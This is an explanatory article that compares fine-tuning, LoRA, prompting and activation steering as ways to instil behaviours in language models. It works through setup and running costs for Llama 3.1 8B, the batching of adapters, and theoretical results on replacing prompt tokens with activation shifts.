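# Fine-tuning, prompting and activation edits compared: what each costs and how far each reaches in aligning a language model to many tasks

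## Three places to change a model's behaviour: weights, input and activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Companies and researchers who use one want it to behave in certain ways, for example to tell the truth, stay polite or refuse a topic. Each such behaviour, value or restriction is an alignment task. They can intervene in three places. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that store the results of training. Prompting puts instructions or examples in the model's input. Activation editing, also called activation steering or representation editing, changes the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output, and leaves the weights unchanged.

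Any of the three may work for a single behaviour. Choosing between them is harder when there are many behaviours, because the resources needed may be trivial for one but not for five hundred, and because behaviours that work alone can interfere with each other.

### From tokens to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block gathers information for every token from the tokens before it, and a feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's activation at that layer. In GPT-2-XL, a model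 with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, the stack has 48 layers and each activation in the residual stream holds 1,600 numbers.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. It stores the attention data for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and this cache grows with the length of the text.

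Suppose a user asks when a small town got its first railway station, and the model's training data held nothing reliable about it. The model will often give a year anyway, in the same tone it uses for well-known dates. The operator would like it to admit uncertainty instead, and could change any of the three things that determine the next token: the weights, the input tokens, or the activations that the model computes from those tokens.

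### Changing the weights

Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and allows every weight to change. For the railway case, a developer would collect questions that the model tends to get wrong and pair them with answers such as "I'm not sure". The developer would also include questions that the model gets right, with their plain answers, so that it doesn't learn to hedge about everything. For each example, the training software works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the wanted answer, a step called the backward pass. It then adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. The result is a complete new set of weights, with which the model gives hedged answers without an instruction in the prompt. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, list heavy computing and storage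 among the method's drawbacks, along with catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erodes the model's earlier abilities.

Preference training is a form of fine-tuning that uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of several answers they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. For the railway question, a pair would contain an invented year, marked as worse, and an admission of doubt, marked as better. Nobody has to write the ideal answer, which helps with behaviours that are easier to recognise than to describe.

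Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes all this lighter. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a W of 1,600 by 1,600 numbers, B might be 1,600 by 8 and A 8 by 1,600. Training then adjusts 25,600 numbers in place of 2.56 million. The shared inner dimension, here 8, is the rank, and it limits how varied a change the product BA can make. After training, a developer can add BA into W once and for all, or keep the two thin matrices in a separate small file and swap them in when a request needs them. The saving is in weights and memory, though, and does not carry over to examples: Ostermann and colleagues note that standard LoRA needs about as much training data as full fine-tuning.

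### Changing the input

Prompting takes minutes and requires no training. The operator writes a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's input, with a line such as "If you are not sure of a fact, say so." Or the operator supplies a few worked examples, perhaps three obscure questions that each get an admission of ignorance and one easy question that gets a firm answer. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and the model's ability to pick up a task from such examples is in-context learning. The extra tokens pass through the layers like any others, and attention carries information from them to the tokens of the answer. A prompt therefore changes activations too, but the operator controls those changes only indirectly, through the choice of words.

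The instruction must be included in every request, where it takes up part of the context window (the limited length of text a model can process at once) and space in the key-value cache. Models can also respond differently to equivalent instructions in different words or formats, and even to the same examples in a different order, which is why Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting's reliability as middling. They also cite "prompt drift", where a small rewording meant to improve one behaviour disturbs others.

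Soft prompts share features of both prompting and fine-tuning. They are vectors that a developer places before the input like extra tokens, but their values come from training and do not correspond to words. They require similar resources to LoRA, since someone must still gather data and run backward passes.

### Editing the activations

The simplest activation edit adds a fixed vector at a chosen layer:

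h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model has just computed, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The layers above process h′ as they would any other activation. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged. A negative α steers in the opposite direction, which in the railway example pushes the model towards even more confident fabrication.

The vector v usually comes from a difference in means:

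v = (average of h over examples with the behaviour) − (average of h over examples without it)

To get a vector for admitting uncertainty, a developer could write two answers to each of a hundred questions, one hedged and one confidently wrong. The developer runs them all through the model, records the activations at, say, layer 20, averages them within each group, and subtracts the confident average from the hedged one. Whatever the groups share, such as the topics and the form of the questions, should largely cancel. The developer hopes the remainder is the difference between hedging and bluffing, but it will also contain any accidental difference between the groups, such as the hedged answers being longer.

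In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the differences in activations between paired responses, such as one factual and one hallucinatory (fluent but made-up). They then added the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt in Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The contrast can also come from the instructions. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, adapted from earlier work, in which the developer tells the model to be honest in one set of inputs and to lie in the other, then takes the difference in activations. The developer uses this vector to guide the training of a LoRA module, so the end result is a change to the weights. The survey's term "representation engineering" therefore covers more than activation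 editing.

All of this relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as truthfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Ostermann and colleagues accept approximate linearity, which need not hold everywhere, as long as adding a vector has a predictable effect. The railway example shows where a fixed vector might still go wrong. The edit adds the same v when a user asks about the French Revolution, and the formula does not distinguish questions the model can answer from those it cannot. Whether the model still answers firmly depends on how the later layers process the altered activation, which can only be determined by testing.

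Other activation edits take more work to prepare. Some are learned by optimisation. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT), for example, trains small low-rank changes to the activations at selected layers and token positions, so it needs training data and backward passes, much as LoRA does. Others use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many separate features, some of which a person can interpret and then turn up or down. Training a sparse autoencoder takes on the order of billions of activation datapoints. People who say activation editing takes few resources nearly always mean the difference-based kind.

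### The claims of 2023

The method's reputation for needing few resources comes largely from *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The developer runs the model on both prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. The developer then multiplies the difference by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15, and adds it to the activations near the start of the user's text. With this vector added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

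They wrote that fine-tuning and RLHF take far more computing and effort than their own method, which needs no labelled data or backward passes and runs on any machine that can run the model. They found most of their example vectors in minutes. They described reliable control of language models as an unsolved problem and listed prompt engineering among the existing attempts, though they did not quite call prompting unreliable. They objected that a word is either in a prompt or not, while a vector can have any strength, and that long instructions use up the context window. They also suggested that activation edits might control some properties that no prompt can.

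The paper shows that the basic effect is real, but its comparison with prompting is much weaker. On one test prompt, more than 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word after the best-placed edit, against about 2% without it. On a toxicity benchmark where lower is better, Meta's 6.7-billion-weight OPT model scored 0.134 unaided, 0.112 with the edit and 0.200 with a prompt. A prompt that makes the output more toxic than no prompt is a poor stand-in for prompting in general, and OPT had not been trained to follow instructions. In a separate test, the same team compared the wedding vector with a prompt containing only the word "weddings". The prompt made the model noticeably worse at predicting unrelated text and the vector did not, but the team acknowledged that nobody who wanted wedding talk would write that prompt.

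The paper's claim of lower cost than fine-tuning rests on a plausible argument rather than a direct comparison, because the toxicity and sentiment tables include no fine-tuned version of the same model. Its most striking figure is that training is millions of times more demanding than running a frontier model, but we can infer little from this about the cost of teaching an existing model one new behaviour with LoRA.

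Turner and colleagues considered their method less user-friendly than simple prompting, because someone has to search for a prompt pair, a layer and a coefficient. They could not say when a large coefficient would damage the model's abilities. They also searched by hand for an hour without finding a vector that would make GPT-2-XL talk in French. An edit needs access to activations, so customers of a commercial model could not use the method unless the provider built it in.

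Wehner and colleagues still repeated the favourable claims two years later. After reviewing more than 130 papers, they wrote that such methods can be cheaper, more flexible and more data-efficient than the alternatives, and tend to control behaviour more effectively. Experiments can check these claims. For example, researchers have used AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for adding a chosen concept to a model's answers, to compare activation edits with prompts and fine-tuning.

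### What cost and reach mean

A fair comparison separates setup cost from running cost. Setup cost covers what someone spends once for each new behaviour, including the examples, the computing for training or for extracting a vector, and the hours spent drafting prompts or searching for a good layer and strength. Running cost is the extra memory and computing for each request or generated token. A system prompt takes almost nothing to set up but adds to the running cost of every request. A LoRA correction needs a training run first, but once the developer has added it into the weights, it has no extra running cost per token. A developer whose service answers fifty questions a day could reasonably choose a different method from one whose service answers fifty million, even for the same behaviour.

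A method's reach has four parts. The first is the number of behaviours it can instil. Admitting uncertainty may have a usable direction in activation space, but a rule like "refer refund requests over 200 euros to a manager" has no obvious pair of opposites from which to compute a vector, though it is simple to write in a prompt. The second is strength, or how far the method can shift behaviour before the text becomes incoherent. The third is the range of inputs on which the change holds. A model that admits uncertainty on trivia questions in English may still guess confidently in Polish, twenty turns into a conversation, or about medicine. The fourth is whether changes can be combined, since an operator who wants honest uncertainty will probably want brevity and a dozen other behaviours at the same time.

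Side effects, the unintended changes in fluency, ability or safety, need to be measured separately because measuring only the target behaviour would miss them. For example, an edit that reliably produces "I'm not sure" has good reach on that task even if it also ruins the model's arithmetic.

### Eight criteria from the literature

Ostermann and colleagues presented a more detailed scheme at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They argue that activation editing belongs beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting models, and they rate all of these on eight criteria. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus that they systematically report a limitation or cost, and a zero that the evidence is mixed or thin or depends on the task. These are their ratings for four of the methods:

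| Criterion | Meaning | Prompting | Full fine-tuning and RLHF | LoRA | Difference-based edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable behaviour across repeated trials and similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | Carries over to settings absent from training | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity | Changes the target and little else | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | Low demands in training and in use | + | − | + | + |
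| Data efficiency | Works with few or noisy examples | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability | Combines with other adaptations without harm | + | − | + | 0 |
| Usability | Easy to apply and evaluate | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo or adjust | + | − | + | + |

Difference-based edits look strong in this table, with no minus ratings. However, the ratings are the authors' reading of other people's papers. They ran no experiments and call the result "indicative rather than definitive". The literature is also uneven. The authors counted 188 conference abstracts from 2025 that contained the word "steer" and about 1,800 that contained "prompt". A zero can therefore mean that studies disagree or that there are hardly any.

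Some entries are debatable. LoRA gets a plus for composability, although combining several LoRA modules cleanly remains challenging, according to the same paper. Full fine-tuning gets a minus for reversibility on the grounds that going back means retraining from the base model, but a developer who kept a copy of the old weights can load them. The compute efficiency rating combines the compute needed for setup with the compute needed to run the model. Prompting therefore gets a plus mainly because it needs no training, and the rating doesn't reflect the compute that a long prompt uses over millions of requests.

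The scheme also doesn't rate how strongly a method can instil a behaviour or how many different behaviours it can instil. Ostermann and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote, warning that methods with similar ratings may still differ substantially in accuracy.

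## Cost by calculation: one more behaviour and one more token

Setup cost and running cost fit into one formula:

total cost = (number of behaviours × setup cost) + (tokens served × running cost)

A model's dimensions are enough to calculate the compute needed to add one more behaviour or process one more token, because a transformer does nearly the same arithmetic for every token, whatever the text is about. Compute is measured in operations, each a single multiplication or addition, and storage is measured separately in bytes. These calculations can't show whether a method works, so the comparison assumes that a prompt, a LoRA correction and a steering vector would all instil the behaviour equally well.

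The worked example uses Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. Stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, it takes up 16 GB. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions: 32 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers, and feedforward networks 14,336 numbers wide. Each attention block has 32 heads, parallel units that each draw information from the earlier tokens. For every earlier token, the model stores a key, which determines how much attention that token gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. To save memory, the 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. The behaviour to be added is admitting uncertainty, as in the railway example, and the competing prompt is 400 tokens long, enough for an instruction and a few worked examples.

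### Setup cost

When a token passes through a weight matrix, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass therefore takes about 2 operations per weight, or 16 billion per token. Training adds a backward pass, which takes another 4 operations per weight according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Full fine-tuning therefore takes about 6 operations per weight for each token.

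LoRA avoids part of this computation. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains that half of the backward pass carries the error signal to the layer below, and the other half calculates how each weight should change. LoRA needs the first half but can skip the second for the frozen weights. That leaves about 4 operations per weight, plus a little for the two thin matrices, so a LoRA run takes slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning on the same data.

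The amount of data is an assumption. In the AxBench experiments, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Allowing 1,000 tokens of training per example, for instance 250 tokens read four times, gives 144,000 tokens. LoRA training then takes

4 × 8 billion × 144,000 ≈ 4,600 trillion operations

and full fine-tuning about 6,900 trillion. These numbers sound enormous, but the LoRA run equals the arithmetic for generating 288,000 tokens, or some 1,400 answers of 200 tokens each.

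Computing a difference in means needs no backward pass, and the model processes each example only once. For the same 144 examples, this takes about 580 trillion operations, an eighth of what the LoRA run takes. The developer could reduce this further by stopping each pass at the layer where the vector is added. Processing a 400-token prompt once takes 6.4 trillion operations.

The methods differ far more in storage than in computing. Full fine-tuning adds 16 GB for every behaviour. A LoRA correction of rank r to a matrix has r × (inputs + outputs) numbers. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has seven such matrices, four for attention and three in the feedforward network, and their inputs and outputs add up to 81,920. At rank 8, the corrections for all 32 layers have 21 million numbers, which take up 42 MB.

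This assumes that the developer adapts all seven matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the method, adapted only the attention matrices, which would take a third of the space. But Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA learned less well, even when a higher rank gave it as many trainable numbers, so the larger figure is safer for planning.

A steering vector holds 4,096 numbers and takes 8 kB. The text of the prompt takes about 1.6 kB, but the model also caches the keys and values computed from it. For each token, the cache holds 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers in each of the 32 layers, which takes 131 kB. The cache for 400 tokens takes 52 MB, slightly more than the LoRA correction.

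Full fine-tuning also needs much more memory. It has to store a gradient (the direction in which to change a weight) and usually two running averages for every weight, often at 32 bits each. For 8 billion weights, that comes to about 112 GB including the model, but not activations. LoRA avoids nearly all of this extra memory, and Thinking Machines could train with it on hardware only slightly larger than they needed to run the model.

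### Running cost

Full fine-tuning adds no computation per token, and neither does LoRA if the developer merges BA into W. If the developer keeps the thin matrices B and A separate, every token must also pass through them. Their 21 million numbers take 2 operations each, which adds 42 million operations to the usual 16 billion, or 0.26%.

The computation a prompt adds depends almost entirely on caching. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that token, so when many requests start with the same system prompt, the server can compute them once and reuse them. Attention must still compare each new token with the 400 stored keys and combine information from the 400 stored values, which takes 4 × 4,096 operations per stored token in each layer. Over 400 tokens and 32 layers, that is 210 million operations, or 1.3% extra per generated token.

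Without a cache, the model processes the prompt again for each request. Processing 400 tokens of instructions takes twice as much computing as generating a 200-token answer. This extra computing is far larger than any other difference between the methods in the computing needed to run them.

Applying a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions if the developer has already multiplied the vector by the steering strength. That is about one extra operation for every four million the model already performs.

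| Method | Setup computing per behaviour, in trillions of operations | Storage per behaviour | Extra computing per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6,900 | 16 GB | None |
| LoRA, merged | 4,600 | 16 GB | None |
| LoRA, unmerged | 4,600 | 42 MB | 0.26% |
| Prompt, cached | 6.4 | 52 MB | 1.3% |
| Prompt, uncached | None | 1.6 kB | About 200% for a 200-token answer |
| Steering vector | 580 | 8 kB | 0.00003% |

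### The break-even point

LoRA becomes cheaper than a prompt once the savings on each token have paid for the training:

break-even tokens = (LoRA setup − prompt setup) ÷ (prompt running cost − LoRA running cost)

The prompt's setup is small enough to ignore. Against a cached prompt, a merged LoRA breaks even after 4,600 trillion ÷ 210 million, or about 22 million, generated tokens. An unmerged one saves slightly less per token and needs about 28 million, while a steering vector needs about 3 million. LoRA training takes as much computing as reading the prompt 720 times, so against an uncached prompt it breaks even after 720 requests.

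All of these break-even points move in proportion to the assumptions. Break-even comes ten times later if training takes ten times as many tokens, or if the prompt is a single line of 40 tokens instead of 400.

At 200 tokens per answer, 22 million tokens is about 110,000 answers. A service that handles fifty million questions a day produces that many in about three minutes, while one that handles fifty a day needs six years. The smaller service may not benefit from caching, however, because it receives only one question every half hour, and there is little reason to keep 52 MB in a server's limited memory between questions. If the model processes the prompt again for each question, LoRA breaks even after two weeks.

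### From one behaviour to 10,000

The first term of the cost formula grows with the number of behaviours. Suppose an operator has a different behaviour for each customer, so that every request needs exactly one:

| | 1 behaviour | 100 behaviours | 10,000 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuned copies, or merged LoRA | 16 GB | 1.6 TB | 160 TB |
| Separate LoRA corrections | 42 MB | 4.2 GB | 420 GB |
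| Cached prompts | 52 MB | 5.2 GB | 520 GB |
| Steering vectors | 8 kB | 0.8 MB | 82 MB |
| Generated tokens before merged LoRA beats cached prompts | 22 million | 2.2 billion | 220 billion |

Each behaviour still needs the same number of tokens to break even, but the behaviours now share the traffic. If the service generates a billion tokens a day, LoRA breaks even in about half an hour with one behaviour, two days with 100 and seven months with 10,000. These times assume that every behaviour gets an equal share of the traffic. In practice, a few customers will probably send most of the requests, and training for the rest may never break even unless a hypernetwork can produce the corrections without a separate training run for each.

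Memory is a separate limit. *All About Transformer Inference*, a later chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a server with eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. The chips have 128 GiB of fast memory in total, and the host computer has around 450 GiB of slower memory, from which the server can load a stored cache when a request needs it. The slower memory could just hold the 10,000 LoRA corrections, but not the 10,000 prompt caches. The vectors would fit in almost any memory. An operator who runs out of room for caches can delete the least used ones and have the model read those prompts again.

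The calculation changes if each request needs all the behaviours at once. Combining 100 prompts of 400 tokens makes a 40,000-token prompt. Even with caching, attending to it increases the computing for each generated token by 130%. A combined prompt for 10,000 behaviours would be four million tokens long, far beyond the model's context window. A developer could instead train one LoRA correction on the examples for all the behaviours, and the computing per token would stay the same. The developer could also add 100 vectors for the same layer together in advance. The sum is a single vector, so applying it still takes 4,096 additions per token. We can't tell from the operation count whether it would produce all 100 behaviours, or even coherent text.

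### Why merged adapters don't mix

Merged LoRA adds no computing at run time, as the table shows, so it is the right choice for a single behaviour that applies to all traffic. It stops being the right choice when one server has to offer many behaviours at the same time, because of how servers share work between users.

To generate a token, the chip must read all 16 GB of weights from its memory, so a server handles requests in batches. If 32 users are waiting, it reads the weights once to produce the next token for all 32. After merging, users with different behaviours can't share that read, because each behaviour has its own version of W. For 32 users with 32 different behaviours, the server would need 32 complete copies of the model and would read 514 GB to produce one token for each user.

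Hu and colleagues pointed out that a server can keep one copy of the model and switch behaviours by subtracting one BA and adding another, but it can then serve only one behaviour at a time. They suggested leaving the corrections unmerged where latency (the delay users experience) isn't critical. Their storage figures depend on keeping the corrections separate. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they calculated that 100 adapted versions would take 354 GB as one model plus 100 small corrections, compared with 35 TB as full copies.

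Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, built a serving system around the unmerged form. For an input x, the adapted matrix gives

x(W + BA) = xW + xBA

in their convention, where x is a row and the thin matrices are arranged to match. The system computes the expensive part, xW, for the whole batch together, and the small correction separately for each request. In the 32-user example, the server now reads the 16 GB of shared weights once and 32 corrections of 42 MB each, 17.4 GB altogether. It performs slightly more arithmetic than with merged weights but reads about thirty times less memory.

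The small corrections are hard to compute efficiently because they may have different ranks and the requests have different lengths. Standard routines for batches of equal-sized matrices would waste much of their work on padding, so Sheng and colleagues wrote their own GPU routines. They also kept all the corrections in the host's main memory, predicted which ones the next batch would need, and loaded them in advance. On the GPU, corrections and key-value caches share one pool of memory. In the Llama example, a rank-8 correction takes the same amount of memory as the cache of a 320-token prompt.

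A server could avoid some of this by waiting until several requests for the same behaviour have arrived. Sheng and colleagues considered such grouping and warned that it can increase average delays or treat some behaviours unfairly. *EdgeLoRA* (2025), which describes a system for small devices, adds that requests for the same correction are relatively rare when many customers share a server, so there is little to group. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), the corrections of different users still can't go into the one large multiplication that handles the shared weights, at least in LoRA's standard form.

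Researchers also use "merging" to mean adding several LoRA corrections to the same model so that it acquires all of their behaviours. This would avoid the extra copies, but *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites earlier findings that combining LoRA-trained models this way often reduces performance significantly.

Steering vectors are much easier to batch. Each request has its own activation at the chosen layer, so the server can add a different vector to each activation. For 32 requests, the vectors take up 262 kB in total.

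### When reading takes longer than calculating

The batching problem shows a weakness in the break-even figure, which treats all operations as equal even though a chip can spend time waiting for data. According to How To Scale Your Model, a TPU v5e can perform about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Training and prompt reading keep the chip calculating because it uses each weight it reads to process many tokens. During generation, it usually has to wait for data unless the batch contains hundreds of requests.

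Attention to a cached prompt is especially inefficient. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B performs 210 million operations on 52 MB of data, or 4 operations per byte. On a TPU v5e, the arithmetic would take about one microsecond and reading the data about 64. LoRA training, which is limited by arithmetic, would take at least 23 seconds. Dividing 23 seconds by 64 microseconds gives a break-even point for merged LoRA of around 370,000 tokens, a sixtieth of the earlier figure. Training never reaches a chip's full speed, and at 40% of it the break-even point would be about 900,000 tokens.

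The estimate is rough, and some serving software could raise it again by reading a shared prompt once for the whole batch. It also doesn't apply to unmerged LoRA. If every request in a batch uses a different correction, the chip reads 42 MB per request, compared with 52 MB for a prompt, so most of the advantage disappears. The figure of 720 uncached readings is more reliable than either estimate for cached prompts because it compares two tasks that are both limited by arithmetic.

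Small additions can still slow a model down. Hu and colleagues measured this for adapter layers, an older method that inserts small layers into the network. In GPT-2 medium, these layers contained 11 million weights, about 3% of the model's size. With a single short input, they slowed the model by 21% or 30%, depending on the design, because the chip has to finish one layer before it can start the next. With a batch of 16 longer inputs, the slowdown was 5% to 8%. Unmerged LoRA can run alongside the main multiplication, so it should cause less delay, but it still adds steps.

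Some steps have a fixed delay no matter how little they compute. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* describes a routine that combines data from several GPUs and takes 30 microseconds to handle a single byte. The vector's 0.00003% covers only its arithmetic, so it probably underestimates the added time, which depends on the software and has to be measured.

### Does the saving from vectors matter?

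In *On representation steering* (July 2025), Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of AxBench, objects to papers that say activation edits add very little overhead without comparing them with a cached prompt. For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, he concluded that a prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds less than 0.06% to computing or to the key-value cache once the total context exceeds 4,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, he put the overhead below 0.01%. If so, using a vector instead of a prompt can save almost nothing, and it still requires extra files and integration work.

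Wu's figures are unreliable because his calculation contains two errors. He used attention keys and values of 64 numbers each, which is the size of a single attention head, but a model of this width has dozens of heads. His formula for the total computing also omits the feedforward layers, although he says that they dominate. These errors work in opposite directions, since the first understates the computing needed for the prompt and the second understates the total.

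Another problem is that his table of computing overhead doesn't follow from the formula. For a 400-token prompt, the overhead in the table falls steeply as the context grows, while the formula gives about 0.11% at every length he considered. For a 50-token prompt, the formula gives about 0.014%. At 16,000 tokens, he reports 0.001% for the longer prompt and 0.0001% for the shorter one, which look like the formula's results written as fractions and mislabelled as percentages.

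Recomputing with all the heads and layers of Llama 3.1 8B gives the following for a 400-token prompt:

| Total context, in tokens | Computing overhead in Wu's table | Overhead from Wu's formula | Recomputed share of computing | Share of key-value cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.56% | 0.11% | 1.28% | 78% |
| 4,096 | 0.24% | 0.11% | 1.15% | 9.8% |
| 16,384 | 0.06% | 0.11% | 0.85% | 2.4% |

The last column doesn't depend on the model's dimensions, because a prompt's share of the cache equals its share of the tokens. At 4,096 tokens, 400 tokens of instructions take up 9.8% of the cache, far more than 0.06%. Wu correctly gives about 2.5% for a 100-token prompt at that length.

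He also assumed a LoRA correction at only one layer, which made his estimate too low. The 42 MB correction to every matrix would equal 7.8% of the cache at 4,096 tokens, not far below the prompt. He overestimated the steering vector's size, putting it at 0.02% of the cache. With the correct number of keys and values, it is closer to 0.0015%.

For a short cached prompt, Wu's practical conclusion largely holds. Saving about 1% of the computing is a poor reason to adopt a method that might work less well, and he was right to ask people who propose new methods to show their calculations. But his claim that the prompt's relative share of the computing vanishes in long contexts is misleading. The prompt adds the same 210 million operations to each generated token at any context length, and its share falls only because the rest of the context takes more computing. An operator serving a billion tokens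 does the same amount of extra computing for the prompt either way. His argument also fails for a prompt of 40,000 tokens, or one that the server can't keep in its cache. Wu still saw a case for activation edits, based on resistance to users who try to override instructions rather than on savings in computing.

### The work around the computing

People's time may cost more than any of this computing. A training run takes 23 seconds of chip time at full speed, or a minute or two in practice, but it needs examples first. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write the positive ones for less than $0.00006 each, so the data for one AxBench concept costs under a cent. That works for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, because the answers need to do little more than mention it. For the railway behaviour, someone has to know which answers the model gets wrong. If a person spends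 five minutes checking each of 144 examples, one behaviour takes 12 hours and 10,000 behaviours take 120,000 hours. Fine-tuning and vector extraction both require this checking, while a prompt with three examples mostly avoids it.

Vectors also require a search for the right steering strength, which nobody can calculate in advance. In AxBench, the steered model answers ten instructions at each candidate strength, and a language model rates every answer for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. Half of the instructions are used to choose the strength and the other half to score the result. Testing ten strengths therefore takes 100 answers and 300 ratings for one concept, or three million ratings for 10,000 behaviours. At 200 tokens per answer, generating the answers for one concept takes more than half as much computing as extracting the vector, not counting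 the ratings. LoRA requires choices too, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), and prompts need redrafting. All three methods then need tests for side effects, which can easily take longer than the setup.

Much of this work has to be repeated when the operator moves to a new base model. A LoRA correction fits only the weights it was trained with, and a steering vector is a direction in one model's activations. A prompt's text carries over, although it needs retesting, and the server can recompute its cache in one reading. If the operator replaces the base model every six months, each LoRA-trained behaviour has to produce 22 million tokens in that time, or about 600 answers a day, before its training takes less computing than a cached prompt, as counted in operations.

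## Theory: when one method can reproduce another's effect

The cost calculations assumed that a prompt, a LoRA correction and a steering vector would all instil a behaviour equally well. Mathematical analysis can help show whether this is possible in principle, because all three methods change the activations from which the model computes its next token. If two methods can produce the same activations, an operator can choose between them on cost alone. But prompts and steering vectors may be unable to instil some behaviours if only a weight change, such as LoRA, can produce the necessary activations.

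Several of the relevant results are existence theorems. They prove that a suitable edit exists under stated conditions, but not that a procedure that takes little compute, such as taking a difference in means, will find it.

### Replacing a prompt token with a shift

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compare adding a token to the prompt with shifting the activation of a token that is already there. Their first theorem concerns a single attention head. The head computes a query for the token it is working on. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger its weight a, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

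output = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Suppose the last token of the user's text has a weight of 1 and the other tokens have a combined weight of 4. Adding a prompt token with a weight of 3 raises the total from 5 to 8. To get the same output without the prompt token, the operator has to give the user's last token a weight of 4 and a value made up of one quarter of its original value and three quarters of the prompt token's.

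A single shift can achieve this. Moving the last token's activation three quarters of the way towards the prompt token's activation gives exactly the right value, because a value is a linear function of the activation. The weight will usually still be wrong, so the shift needs a second component that changes the key without changing the value. The theorem therefore assumes that some direction has no effect on the value but affects how well the key matches the query. This is a mild condition for one head. In Llama 3.1 8B, a head reduces an activation of 4,096 numbers to a value of 128, so at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on the value.

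The other assumption is more restrictive. Zhu and Zhu hold all the other activations fixed and build the shift for one particular query. They prove that the same shift still works for a different query as long as the difference between the two queries avoids at most two directions. For other queries, the mismatch grows at most in proportion to their distance from the set of queries for which the shift works.

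This is also why the match weakens for longer prompts. Each extra token in the prompt, and each extra token the operator steers, can have a key that points in a new direction, which later queries must avoid. With keys of 128 numbers, a prompt of a few tokens leaves most directions free. The 400-token prompt from the cost example could use up all 128, and the proof would then guarantee a match only for the query the shift was built for. Zhu and Zhu checked the pattern on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The error was very small for queries within the permitted set and grew as queries moved away from it. Longer prompts tended to produce larger errors.

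Zhu and Zhu say explicitly that they have not established that a shift is equivalent to a prompt for a whole model. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and a shift that works for one will generally not work for another. They acknowledge that an exact shift for several heads at once may not exist. Each layer might also need its own shift, and during free generation a small mismatch can change one token, which can then change the rest of the answer.

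The constructed shift also depends on the prompt and the context, whereas an operator wants one vector to use on every request. Zhu and Zhu compared their shifts for a safety prompt with an ordinary difference in means. They call the two directions "highly correlated" in the main text but claim only partial alignment in the appendix, which is the safer reading.

### Steering only the start of an answer

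A prompt can influence the whole answer even though it comes before it, but most activation edits add the vector again at every generated token. Zhu and Zhu tested whether this repetition is necessary. Their method, Prefix Steering, applies the edit only at the last token of the prompt and, in some versions, at the next few tokens.

Zhu and Zhu used two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion weights. Three of the five tasks were refusing harmful requests, answering with positive sentiment and answering politely. In the other two, the model had to solve a maths problem and give the final answer in a set format, either inside a LaTeX box or as plain text. Each vector was a difference between mean activations. For the first three tasks, the means came from 100 examples with the behaviour and 100 without. Zhu and Zhu either added the vector to the activation or turned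 the activation to a chosen angle from the vector. To measure the loss of ability, they used multiple-choice exam questions for the first three tasks and the correctness of the maths answers for the other two.

Edits at one or five tokens often kept much of the control that continuous steering achieved, and reduced the models' general ability less. In the formatting tasks, an edit at the start still influenced the format of the final answer, even though the model wrote out its reasoning in between. Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box their maths answers, so the plain-text instruction has to counteract that tendency.

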